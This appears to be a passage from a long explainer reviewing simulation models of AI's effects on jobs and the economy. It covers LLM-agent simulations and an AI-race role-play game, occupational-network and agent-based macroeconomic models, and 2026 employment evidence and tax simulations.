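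Simulations of AI races have the same problem, since language models have probably been trained on a great deal of writing about such races. Several patterns in the four-developer simulation had already appeared in games with human players, including unstable races and companies siding with their own countries. The report on those games came out in 2024, so the language models may have been trained on it.

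### How researchers check these simulations

In a March 2025 search, Larooij and Törnberg found 35 studies in which language models interacted to simulate human social behaviour. Subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable, were the main form of validation in 22 of the studies and the only form in 15. Most of the studies ran their simulation only once, even though a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

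Roughly half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, but often tested the wrong thing. For example, a study of how an algorithm spreads posts on social media might check whether the posts read like human ones rather than whether the agents share posts as people do. Similarly, the starting population in Hu and colleagues' study closely matches national statistics only because the program drew the workers from those statistics. A better test would be whether the simulated workers retrain and change jobs as often as real ones.

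Cost is one reason for the lack of repetition. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simulation in which 100 agents each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to a language model. At June 2025 prices, one run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repetitions, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000 or $100,000. (They give the higher figure as half a million dollars, which doesn't match their prices.) Cheaper models would make it easier to repeat a simulation and see how stable its results are, but repetition can't show whether people behave the way the agents do.

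Larooij and Törnberg therefore consider these simulations most useful for exploring ideas at an early stage. They are too complicated to isolate a mechanism as clearly as Schelling's model does, and few have enough supporting evidence to substitute for data about people.

### People playing the same roles

The human games were sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among AI projects, and can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens. A full game takes four to five hours, according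 to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, and a losing side sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying it. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, but rushed agreements near the end often broke down. Even a successful agreement usually left the safety of the final AI system to a roll of the dice.

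These patterns are not forecasts, partly because the players were not typical decision-makers. Most came by word of mouth from groups interested in AI, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people worry about AI risk. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Their expertise may have made their moves more realistic, but they may also have acted out a story about AI races that they already believed.

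Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and unsurprisingly, governments usually fall behind. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the report. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these biases.

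How often something happened in these games is therefore a poor guide to how likely it is in reality. But the games can reveal moves that a simulation has left out. In most of the games, players deceived one another, for example by signing a treaty to stop advancing AI and then continuing in secret. The companies in the four-developer simulation cannot deceive one another, so its finding that communication leads to better outcomes might not hold if they could.

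## A simulation of workers moving between occupations as jobs are automated

In Hu and colleagues' simulation, an unemployed worker who looks for a job has a 57% chance of finding one, however many others are looking. Real job seekers compete for a limited number of vacancies and are suited to only some of them. *Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent-based model of this competition. In a simulated wave of automation, unemployment rises for about a decade, although the total number of jobs stays the same. The automation also harms some workers whose own occupations are barely automated.

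### The network of occupations

The model divides the US labour market into 464 occupations. The links between them are based on job changes recorded in a monthly government survey from 2010 to 2017. For example, if 1,000 cashiers changed occupation and 80 of them became childcare workers, 8% of the moves out of cashier work would lead to childcare. People who change jobs often stay in the same occupation, so each occupation has a link to itself with a strength of 0.55. The remaining 0.45 is divided among its links to other occupations.

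The links reflect what workers want, what they can do and whom employers will hire, but the model uses them only to decide where people apply. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledge that the two do not match exactly. The links also stay fixed, so AI cannot make an occupation easier to enter in the model.

### One period, step by step

Each period lasts 6.75 weeks. Suppose an occupation has 10,000 workers and 200 vacancies. Its current demand for labour is the sum of the two, 10,200. The modeller sets a target demand for each occupation, and in this example the target is 9,700.

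1. **Workers separate from their jobs.** Ordinary turnover removes 1.6% of workers, or 160. Because demand is 500 above the target, employers also shed 16% of the excess, or about 80 more workers.
2. **Vacancies open.** Ordinary turnover creates vacancies equal to 1.2% of employment, or 120. If demand had been 500 below the target, employers would have opened about 80 more.
3. **Unemployed people apply.** Each sends one application. The chance of choosing an occupation is proportional to the strength of the link multiplied by the number of vacancies there.
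4. **Employers hire.** Each vacancy with applicants takes one of them at random. The rest stay open, and this period's new vacancies accept applications only from the next period.
5. **The target moves**, and the steps repeat.

Some vacancies attract several applicants and others none. On average,

hires = vacancies × (1 − e^(−applications / vacancies))

With 100 applications for 100 vacancies, employers therefore fill only about 63.

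In the model, workers in the same occupation are identical, so equations for the average numbers of employed workers, unemployed workers and vacancies closely match the full simulation when the workforce exceeds about 1.4 million. The results depend mainly on the network of occupations, and simulating each worker separately adds little.

### Calibration

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calibrated the model to the Beveridge curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when vacancies are plentiful. At a given vacancy rate, unemployment is usually higher after a recession than before it, so the two rates trace a loop over time. They made total demand rise and fall like a business cycle and searched for the turnover rates, period length and cycle size that best reproduced the US loop from 2007 to 2018.

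They chose 0.55 for the self-links so that about 19% of workers would change occupation each year, the rate found in earlier research. They had no data on how fast employers move towards their targets, but changing this speed had fairly little effect on the results.

Matching one loop in two national rates is a weak test of a model with 464 occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted the curve too closely. When they set the turnover rates without using the curve, the exact numbers changed but the overall pattern did not. They suggest a more demanding approach, calibrating the model to changes in each occupation's employment during past recessions. *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026) gives a new way to estimate the model's parameters.

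### Automation as an assumption

The model takes its main scenario from a 2017 article by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne rather than predicting which jobs AI will automate. Frey and Osborne asked experts whether computers could take over 70 occupations within two decades, then used an algorithm to extend the answers to 702 occupations. This gave each occupation a probability that automating it is technically possible, ignoring cost and regulation.

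Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat this probability as the share of an occupation's work that disappears, which they admit is a simplification. They then assume that everyone works shorter hours, so that the total number of jobs stays constant:

target jobs = present jobs × (1 − share automated) / (1 − average share automated)

If occupations lose 50% of their work on average, everyone works half as many hours as before, so an occupation that loses 72% of its work shrinks by 44% and one that loses 10% grows by 80%. The modellers point out that working hours have fallen over the long run while unemployment has had no trend. But halving hours within 30 years would be far faster than the past decline. The targets follow an S-shaped curve over those 30 years, with most of the change happening in about ten.

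The formula also means that only uneven automation causes unemployment. If AI took over 90% of the work in every occupation, no target would change. Total unemployment barely changes in a second scenario, which scores each occupation by how suitable its tasks are for machine learning, because most occupations have similar scores.

### Unemployment during the transition

To measure the effect of limited mobility, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the simulation with every occupation equally open to every worker. The table gives their results for Frey and Osborne's scenario. Long-term unemployment means unemployment lasting at least 27 weeks.

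| Measure | Before automation | At the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, observed links | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| Unemployment, free movement | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| Long-term unemployment, observed links | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Long-term unemployment, free movement | 1.0% | About 1.0% |

The 2019 preprint *Automation and occupational mobility* states that limits on mobility raise unemployment by roughly 25%, and the journal version gives 29%. Both figures compare unemployment rates of 5.3% and 4.1% before automation begins. At the peak, the difference is 43%. By then, automation has added 1.4 percentage points to unemployment with the observed links between occupations and 0.6 with free movement. In a workforce of 150 million, limited mobility therefore accounts for about 1.2 million of the unemployed people that automation adds at the peak.

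Faster automation makes the rise larger. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the clustering of occupations with similar automation scores, which leaves some displaced workers with few good alternatives nearby. A test in which they shuffled the scores across the network supported this explanation.

### Childcare workers and statistical technicians

An occupation's own automation score is a poor predictor of what happens to its workers. Long-term unemployment falls during the transition for statistical technicians, whose score is above 0.6, because they can easily move into growing occupations. It rises for childcare workers, whose score is below 0.2, because displaced workers from other occupations apply for the same jobs. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both score about 0.72, yet long-term unemployment rises by 21% for dispatchers and falls by about 17% for pharmacy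 aides.

In a small invented example of crowding, three occupations each start with 100 unemployed people and 100 vacancies. Cashiers and childcare workers can do each other's jobs, with a link of 0.45 to the other occupation and 0.55 to their own. Only nurses can apply for nursing jobs, and they apply for no others. Each unemployed person has a 63% chance of being hired in a period.

Shops then install automatic checkouts. The number of unemployed cashiers doubles to 200, and 80 of the 100 cashier vacancies disappear. The other two occupations gain those 80 vacancies between them. Applying the model's rules for one period gives these results.

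| | Cashiers | Childcare workers | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Vacancies | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Applications received | 43 | 257 | 100 |
| Vacancies filled | 18 | 112 | 73 |
| Chance that an unemployed member finds work | 43% | 43% | 73% |

Childcare has 30% more vacancies than before, but 168 of the 257 applicants are former cashiers. Unemployed childcare workers are now no more likely to find work than the cashiers whose jobs were automated. Meanwhile, 77 nursing vacancies go unfilled. If everyone could do every job, employers would make about 221 hires instead of 203.

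Crowding can also take time to develop. In the simulation, unemployment among electricians falls at first, as demand for them grows, and rises later when displaced workers from neighbouring occupations start applying for the same jobs. Low-wage occupations are more likely to suffer from their position in the network, while almost all high-wage ones benefit.

Unemployment among statistical technicians can fall because some have moved to much worse jobs, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that they are better off. The model classifies people by their last job, so a technician who takes work in a shop and later loses it counts as an unemployed shop worker.

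### Wages, retraining and other omissions

The model has no wages. In the example, nursing pay would probably rise until more people trained as nurses. Childcare pay might fall, which would lead families to hire more carers but reduce the incomes of existing ones. The model may therefore overstate unemployment and miss losses of income. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) includes both wages and slow movement between occupations. It finds that over four decades of gradual automation, changes in employment absorbed about two-thirds of the shift in demand for labour. If AI reached the same scale by 2030, workers would have less time to move, and the effects would be much more unequal. This supports the idea that clustering traps workers, even when wages can adjust.

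The list of occupations is also fixed, so no new kinds of work can appear in the model. New occupations could relieve crowding if displaced workers could enter them, but those that required years of training would do little for cashiers.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested a simple form of retraining. They added links between occupations with similar work activities when long-term unemployment was rising in one and falling in the other, and this reduced the harm. The test didn't include the cost or length of training. Dworkin (2019), in *Network-driven differences in mobility and optimal transitions among automatable jobs*, used a network based on skills and reached a compatible conclusion, that recommendations for new jobs are better when they are based on shared skills as well as automation risk and job growth.

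The assumption that total demand stays constant matters most if automation reduces what consumers can spend, a possibility that economy-wide models examine. In the preprint, a 5% fall in total demand raises unemployment across occupations, including those with low automation scores.

### Later uses of the network

*Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil* (2025) adds regions to the model, whereas the original assumes that workers can move anywhere. The paper simulates growth led by farming or by manufacturing, but not automation. Occupations with the same change in demand still end up with different levels of unemployment, depending on demand in the occupations around them. The crowding effect therefore also appears with Brazilian data, although the rules that produce it are much the same.

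*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, places estimates of exposure to recent AI on a network of US occupations linked by shared work activities. It warns that large job losses in important clusters could cut off workers' routes to other occupations. The network shows where trouble might start, but estimating unemployment would also require a simulation.

Updating the scenario could change which occupations become crowded. The Bank of Canada lists data entry clerks, receptionists and customer service representatives among the workers most exposed to AI, and electricians, carpenters and nurses among the least. Displaced clerks would crowd the less exposed occupations only if enough of them could enter.

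### Employment data from 2026

The clearest change so far is in the hiring of young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

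Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. When they compared only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, young workers' employment growth differed by 18 percentage points, but by only 9 points after they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation. This could mean that something else hurt young graduates, or that AI mainly affects the work graduates do. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

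France has a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Contract terminations have also fallen, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

The Canadian evidence is weaker. Mehdi and Frenette's Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. They could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic, population change and trade tensions. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that a later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence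 that AI caused the decline.

### Which predictions the data can test

These data count against the model's rule for shrinking an occupation. In the simulation, employers with too many workers shed more of them while continuing to open their ordinary vacancies. In the US data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that separation rates fell among young workers at both ends of the exposure scale, at least as much at the exposed end, and that the gap between the two ends came from hiring. The Bank of Canada estimated that fully exposed workers' disadvantage in finding a job, relative to unexposed workers, grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–19 to 13.9 in 2025, while the difference in separations barely changed. No real occupation is fully exposed or fully unexposed, so these estimates are upper limits.

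The rule would be easy to change. Ordinary turnover in the model removes about 12% of an occupation's workers each year, so employers could shrink a workforce quite quickly by not replacing those who leave. This would shift the burden from people who have jobs to people looking for one. Showing the effect on young people would require a larger change, because workers in the model have no age and nobody enters the workforce or retires.

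Leaving out wages looks more defensible in the short run, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had adjusted but base pay had not.

The predicted peak of 6.7% unemployment can't be tested yet. It depends on Frey and Osborne's scores being right, and demand in the simulation is only halfway to its new target after 15 years. Stable total employment less than four years after ChatGPT's release is therefore compatible with the model, but also with AI having little effect on jobs.

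The studies also don't test the model's most distinctive prediction, that displaced workers crowd safer occupations. They group occupations by each one's own exposure, without accounting for the exposure of neighbouring occupations. Movement between the groups can also exaggerate the job losses. If two groups each have 100 workers and five move from the exposed group to the other, employment in the exposed group falls by about 10% relative to the other (95 / 105), although nobody has lost work. Some of the 19% gap could come from such moves, but not all of the young workers found jobs elsewhere, because total employment in their age group fell by 1.9% while employment in every older group grew.

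A direct test would compare occupations that have equally low exposure but differ in how many workers they usually take in from exposed occupations. If the model is right, finding work should have become harder in those that take in many.

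## Agent-based macroeconomic models of automation and unemployment

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' model of occupations keeps the total number of jobs constant. In a real economy, people who lose their income buy less, which can put others out of work. Agent-based macroeconomic models simulate this effect by tracking money between firms, workers, banks and the government. In the best-known family of these models, employment usually recovers from automation if wages rise with productivity and new industries need many workers. When wages depend on competition for jobs instead, average unemployment is about three times as high.

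### Machine makers, firms and workers

Giovanni Dosi and colleagues introduced this family of models in 2010 and called it "Schumpeter meeting Keynes". The name refers to Joseph Schumpeter's view that innovation creates and destroys industries, and John Maynard Keynes's argument that an economy can get stuck with too little spending to employ everyone. *Technological paradigms, labour creation and destruction in a multi-sector agent-based model* (Dosi, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) extended the original model to many industries. The model is stock-flow consistent, meaning every payment is someone else's receipt and every financial asset is someone else's liability.

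Each period has roughly these steps.

1. Machine makers spend a fixed share of their past sales on research. Most successes improve an existing machine or copy a rival's, but a few introduce a new generation of machines.
2. Firms that make consumer goods estimate demand from their recent sales. They order machines if they need more capacity, or if a new machine would pay for itself quickly enough.
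3. Firms that lack cash borrow from a bank, up to a limit based on their past sales.
4. Firms hire or lay off workers. Each unemployed worker applies to a few firms and takes the best offer.
5. Workers spend their wages or unemployment benefits. Firms with better products or lower prices gradually gain customers.
6. Firms that run out of money or customers close, and new ones enter.

Markets in the model need not clear, meaning that supply may not equal demand. A firm can have unsold goods while the people who might have bought them are out of work.

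### Why a wage is both a cost and a source of demand

For a single firm, a wage is a cost. A machine that costs 300 and saves 100 a year in wages pays for itself in three years. If wages double, it pays for itself in a year and a half, so high wages encourage automation. But wages also pay for most of what firms sell.

A small invented economy, much simpler than the model, shows how the two roles interact. Each of 1,000 workers makes 10 units of goods a year and earns enough to buy 8. Firms and the government buy the other 2,000 units. If workers spend everything they earn and firms produce only what they can sell, then

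employment = other purchases / (output per worker − real wage)

which is 2,000 / (10 − 8), or 1,000.

New machines now raise output per worker to 12.5. Firms need only 800 workers to make the same 10,000 units, so they lay off 200. If the real wage is still 8, those 200 people buy 1,600 fewer units. Firms then need only 672 workers, and the next round of layoffs reduces demand again. The table shows where employment settles under different assumptions.

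| After the new machines arrive | Employment |
|---|---|
| Real wage stays at 8 | 444 |
| Real wage stays at 8, and the unemployed receive 40% of it | 675 |
| Real wage rises to 10 | 800 |
| Real wage rises to 10, and the unemployed receive 40% of it | 923 |
| Real wage rises to 10, and other purchases rise by 25% | 1,000 |

The real wage can rise because employers pay more or because prices fall. Firms in Dosi and colleagues' model set prices by adding a margin to their labour costs, so a cheaper production method lowers prices unless firms widen their margins. In the first row of the table, firms keep the whole saving, so their margin rises from 25% to 56%.

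Higher pay alone does not bring back all the jobs. Someone also has to buy the extra output, for example firms that invest more because sales are growing.

Cutting wages would reduce employment in this economy. A single firm that cuts pay can lower its prices and take customers from its rivals, but if every firm cuts the real wage from 8 to 7 before the new machines arrive, employment falls from 1,000 to 667. Other purchases would have to rise by half to prevent this. Economists who favour flexible wages expect lower labour costs to bring some of that extra spending, through investment or exports.

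### New products that need more work

New products are the other way employment can recover in the model. A new generation of machines makes existing goods with less labour, but it can also create a new luxury industry. Workers buy basic goods first. Those who earn more than the median save the rest of their income until they can afford a luxury.

Luxuries take more work because they are more complex, which the model represents as having more production stages, each of which needs workers and machines. In the small economy above, suppose people switch to goods that need 25% more work per unit. Output per worker falls back from 12.5 to 10, and all 1,000 people have jobs again even if the real wage is still 8.

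Dosi and colleagues call rising complexity a fundamental counterweight to labour-saving machines, but in their model it comes from a formula, not from the behaviour of firms. To draw each new industry's complexity, the formula starts with the average of existing industries and adds to it when machines improve, which largely guarantees that new industries need more labour.

This assumption is easier to accept for cars and washing machines than for software, which a small team can supply to millions of people. AI might also do the work in the additional stages. Dosi and colleagues limit their conclusions to capitalism up to about the 1980s. They suggest that weaker wage growth and simpler products could lead to fewer jobs, but leave that simulation for future work.

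### Two kinds of labour market

The main experiment compares two sets of rules for employment. Under the "Fordist" rules, which resemble those of rich countries in the decades after the Second World War, wages rise with productivity and firms lay people off only when they are losing money. Under the "Competitive" rules, firms hire and fire freely, and unemployed workers lower their wage demands.

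In 100 runs of the model in *A complexity view on the future of work* (Dosi, Pereira and colleagues, 2022), unemployment averaged 7% under the Fordist rules and 22% under the Competitive ones. Income was more concentrated in the Competitive economy, and only the top fifth of earners could save enough to buy luxuries. This weakened demand for the goods that needed the most labour. Machine makers also produced fewer radical innovations, so fewer new industries could appear.

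Fordist simulations can turn out much worse than their average. Dosi and colleagues' 2021 paper gives a maximum unemployment rate of 55% in its table of results, although it concludes that no episode of deep technological unemployment occurs under these rules. The other figures in the table vary so little that each is probably an average for a whole run, in which case more than half the workforce was unemployed for most of at least one simulation. The economy had full employment in 41% of periods. Fordist rules seem to make recovery likely but not certain.

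The comparison also changes several rules at once, so it doesn't show whether wage indexation, job protection or something else matters most. The model has no shareholders who spend their dividends, so when income moves from wages to profits, consumer spending falls unless firms invest the money or share it as bonuses. Real shareholders spend less of their income than most workers do, but they do spend some, so the model probably exaggerates this effect.

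Government spending matters as much as wages. In the original version, which had one consumer-goods industry, removing unemployment benefits and the taxes that paid for them cut average growth by 86% and made unemployment 11 times as high. Making innovation easier only partly made up for the lost demand, and growth was still 56% below normal.

### What drives unemployment in the model

The many-industry version has 93 parameters and starting values. Testing every combination of just two values for each would take about 10^28 runs. Dosi and colleagues instead ran the model on a sample of settings chosen to be spread out, and fitted a simpler statistical model to the results. They used the statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in unemployment came from each parameter.

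The most important parameter, with a score of 0.225, was how quickly the better firms in an industry take customers from the others. When this happens faster, a few firms come to dominate and unemployment rises. The number of applications each unemployed worker sends scored 0.137. Dosi and colleagues conclude that unemployment depends far more on competition between firms than on technology.

That conclusion is too strong. The largest possible gain from an innovation scored 0.095, the productivity advantage of new firms 0.053, and the arrival rate of new machine generations 0.046. These add up to 0.194, almost as much as the top parameter's score, although the scores can overlap. The statistical model also predicts the level of unemployment poorly. At the standard settings, its 95% range runs from −13% to 40%, and at extreme settings it predicts rates above 100%. It is better suited to choosing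 which parameters to study with further runs of the full simulation.

### Digital investment in Eurace

Machines in the Schumpeter-Keynes models are physical equipment. In one version of Eurace, another large agent-based model of a whole economy, firms also invest in digital assets such as software. Bertani, Raberto and Teglio (2020), in *The productivity and unemployment effects of the digital transformation*, found a significant correlation between such investment and productivity in real data from the period after the 2008 financial crisis. They used this correlation to guide their additions to the model.

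In Bertani and colleagues' simulations, rapid digital investment eventually caused technological unemployment. Job losses also tend to outweigh new work in the Competitive economy of Dosi and colleagues' model. But the correlation between digital investment and productivity doesn't show that the investment caused the productivity gains, since firms that are already productive may buy more software.

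Unemployment in Eurace also depends on how digital assets enter production. It is lower in the version where they make it easier to substitute between labour and capital than in the version where they raise the productivity of both together.

### A job-search model with three outcomes

Economists can also study technological unemployment without simulating thousands of agents. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, uses a model in which workers and employers take time to find each other. In the model, AI learns from workers and makes them more productive. The worker and the employer then renegotiate, and AI replaces the worker if they can't agree.

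The economy can settle into three long-run states. In one, nobody uses AI. In another, AI has limited capability, and job creation and unemployment are both higher. In the third, AI improves without limit, the economy keeps growing, and employment rises.

Job creation and unemployment can rise together because jobs also end sooner. In an invented example, 1.5% of workers lose their jobs each month and 30% of unemployed people find one. Unemployment settles at 1.5 / (1.5 + 30), or 4.8%. If AI raises the two rates to 4% and 40%, people find work faster but unemployment rises to 9.1%.

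In Wang and Wong's model, with parameters chosen to match US data, productivity triples and employment falls by 23%, with half of the loss in the first five years. If productivity means output per worker, total output would still rise to about 2.3 times its initial level (3 × 0.77). An economy that began with 4% unemployment would end with about 26% if nobody left the labour force.

These figures are less certain than they look because, for plausible parameters, the same starting point can lead to several future paths, including repeated cycles in productivity and unemployment. People's expectations can then determine which path the economy follows. Wang and Wong think this partly explains why AI's effects are uncertain and why studies so far have had mixed findings.

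In the model, the market outcome is also inefficient, even when workers and employers split the gains from a job in the proportion that normally makes such models efficient. The best policy available in the model is to subsidise jobs that AI might displace.

### A spiral of falling demand

Search models usually assume that firms can sell whatever they produce. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) drops this assumption and examines how rapid AI adoption could cause a recession even if AI works well. Chen describes the exercise as a stress test of the economy, not a forecast.

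In Chen's model, people spend more of each dollar of wages than of each dollar of profit. If they spend 80% of wages and 20% of profits, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 50%, consumption falls from 56% to 50% of output. The labour share then changes as follows:

change in labour share = new tasks − direct replacement by AI − β × shortfall in demand

The shortfall is the percentage by which demand falls below what firms expected. It reduces profits, and firms respond by automating more. The parameter β measures how strongly firms respond.

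This gives three possible outcomes. If new tasks appear fast enough, the labour share doesn't fall. If they appear more slowly but AI's capability grows at a moderate pace, the share settles at a lower level. If AI's capability grows faster than a threshold, each fall in demand causes more automation and the labour share collapses to zero.

The danger is greater because spending is concentrated. The top fifth of US earners account for an estimated 47% to 65% of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI can do. They also owe much of the country's $13 trillion in mortgage debt, so job losses among them could also hurt lenders. Chen expects firms to stop hiring before they lay people off, which fits the payroll data of Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

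The case for the third outcome is weak. In the main-text proof, a disturbance to the labour share dies out if automation and the demand feedback are strong relative to the growth of new tasks. Faster automation would then make the economy more stable, the opposite of what Chen concludes. A labour share of zero is also hard to reconcile with Chen's estimate that AI will replace people in roughly half of all tasks, because pay for the remaining tasks would have to collapse as well.

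The spiral also requires firms to keep overestimating demand. If demand falls by 5% every year, firms that expect last year's demand to continue face a 5% shortfall each time and keep speeding up automation. If firms foresee the fall, the shortfall in Chen's equation is zero and the feedback stops. A demand shortage could still continue, but this mechanism would no longer make it worse.

### Where the models disagree

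Three assumptions account for much of the disagreement.

| Model | Can spending stay too low? | Where new work comes from | How firms form expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosi and colleagues | Yes | New industries with more complex products | From recent sales |
| Wang and Wong | No, as in most search models | New jobs that AI makes more productive | By looking ahead |
| Chen | Yes | New tasks, at a rate set by the modeller | They can overestimate demand |

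The assumption about new work probably matters most for the long run. In all three models, automation can be harmless if enough new work appears, but none shows that it will. Chen assumes the rate of task creation grows more slowly than AI's capability. With one value in Chen's range, AI that is four times as capable creates new tasks only twice as fast. Dosi and colleagues assume products keep getting more complex. Data on how many people new AI-based industries employ would help choose between these assumptions.

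The assumption about spending matters more for policy. If firms can always sell their output, a government can concentrate on helping people into jobs. If they can't, retraining redundant workers will not get them jobs until there are buyers for what they would make. In that case, unemployment benefits and public spending would also protect other people's jobs.

### Are the rules arbitrary?

Many economists distrust agent-based models because the modeller can choose almost any rule of thumb. They also argue that people change their behaviour when policy changes, a point Robert Lucas made famous in 1976. Under the Fordist rules, for example, firms lay people off only when losing money. If the government introduced Wang and Wong's job subsidy, real firms might adopt a different rule, but the simulated firms would keep the old one. A forward-looking model would instead calculate the new behaviour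 from the firm's goals.

The number of parameters is another reason for suspicion, because a model with 93 adjustable values can fit many things by accident. Some of the values also have surprising effects. In Dosi and colleagues' tests, the parameter that most influenced how often firms fire workers was the stock of unsold goods that firms aim to keep, which few people would think to check before using the model to judge a labour policy.

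The modellers reply that their rules come from evidence about what firms do, such as adding a margin to costs or asking how soon a machine will pay for itself, and that one model reproduces more than 30 known patterns at once. In that model, for example, firms vary greatly in size and invest in bursts, unemployment falls when vacancies are plentiful, and richer people spend a smaller share of their income on basic goods. Finding a set of rules that produces all of these patterns together is much harder than inventing a rule that produces one of them.

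This is a good reason to take the model seriously, but it is weaker evidence about automation. Some of the patterns follow almost directly from the rules. For example, richer people in the model spend a smaller share on basics because the program caps everyone's spending on basics at the median income. None of the patterns is a measured response of employment to a burst of automation, which the model has to get right here.

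Forward-looking models also require arbitrary choices. In Wang and Wong's model, firms and workers look ahead, but the same starting point can lead to several paths, so selecting one requires something besides the parameters. Looking ahead is also a strong assumption for a technology with no close precedent. A firm that has never bought an AI system may have little to base its expectations on except its recent sales and what its competitors are doing.

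## A simulation of ownership and taxation after automation

In Dosi and colleagues' model, automation can leave firms without enough customers. Leonard Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) instead assumes that the economy always sells everything it can produce, and examines who comes to own the machines and which taxes capture the income from them. In this simulation, wealth taxes reduce inequality far more than an income tax does. If a foreign company owns the AI, however, ordinary taxes don't capture the fees it charges, and the company can use those fees to buy most of the country's capital. Both results depend heavily on how the model represents returns, taxes and trade.

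### Four sectors and one accounting rule

The model has four sectors: 2,000 households, a firm that represents all production, a government and the rest of the world. It runs for 600 periods of about a year each. Robots start to spread in period 60 and AI in period 110.

The simulation is stock-flow consistent, like Dosi and colleagues' model, so every payment one party makes is received by another. *Stock-flow Consistent Macroeconomic Models* (Nikiforos and Zezza, 2017) explains that every flow must also change a stock. For example, a household that spends less than it earns must end the year with more assets or less debt. A $100 purchase therefore needs four entries. The household records the spending and a smaller bank balance, and the shop records the sale and a larger balance.

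The table shows one year in an invented economy that produces 100 units of output.

| | Households | Firm | Government | Rest of the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household purchases | −80 | +80 | | | 0 |
| Government purchases | | +20 | −20 | | 0 |
| Wages | +60 | −60 | | | 0 |
| Licence fee for AI | | −13 | | +13 | 0 |
| Dividends | +27 | −27 | | | 0 |
| Taxes | −15 | | +15 | | 0 |
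| Change in financial wealth | −8 | 0 | −5 | +13 | 0 |

The foreign AI company receives 13 and buys no goods, so it ends the year with 13 more in claims on the country, such as shares. Households and the government together have 13 less. Foreign ownership grows in the same way in Wossnig's model.

### Returns on robots and fees for AI

Wossnig divides production into routine jobs, where people work alongside robots, and cognitive jobs, where they work alongside AI running on computing hardware.

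Manufacturers can always build more robots, so competition drives down the return on owning them. A leading AI model is harder to reproduce, and Wossnig argues that its owner can therefore charge more than it costs to run. The simulation sets this extra charge at a quarter of the value added in the cognitive half, or about 13% of total output.

The firm pays the charge as a licence fee and deducts it as a business cost. In the invented economy, a tax on profits would apply to the 27 units of dividends but not to the 13 units that go abroad. In Wossnig's mature economy, competition has also eliminated the ordinary profits, so corporate tax collects almost nothing.

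### How lasting differences in returns concentrate wealth

Suppose two people each invest $100,000 for 30 years. If one earns 7% every year and the other 2%, they end with about $761,000 and $181,000. If they swap rates every year, both end with about $371,000. Differences in returns therefore concentrate wealth much more when the same people get the higher return every year.

*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) found lasting differences of this kind in Norwegian tax records. The persistent part of people's returns had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points after adjusting for wealth, types of assets and exposure to market risk. Wossnig uses the same figure. Each year, a simulated household keeps 92% of its advantage or disadvantage, so the difference halves in about eight years. New households replace 2% of the population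 each year, which stops fortunes from growing without limit.

Without taxes, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63 and the richest 1% own 24% of household wealth. The Gini rises with the spread in returns, from 0.44 at a standard deviation of 3 points to 0.75 at 7 points.

In this version of the model, the concentration of wealth follows from the returns, whereas an earlier version imposed it directly. The Norwegian data also show that richer people tend to earn higher returns, but Wossnig's parameters don't include this link.

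### Wealth taxes and income taxes

| Policy | Wealth Gini at the end |
|---|---|
| No taxes | 0.63 |
| 30% income tax that funds a basic income | 0.58 |
| Progressive wealth tax | 0.17 |
| Flat wealth tax | 0.15 |

A 1% wealth tax lowers the Gini coefficient to 0.19, which is most of the tax's effect. A 2% tax lowers it to 0.15, and higher rates don't reduce it further. These figures are for the simulated economy after about 600 years of the same policy. By then, the government has saved enough to own most of the capital stock under either kind of tax. The Gini covers only the wealth that households still hold.

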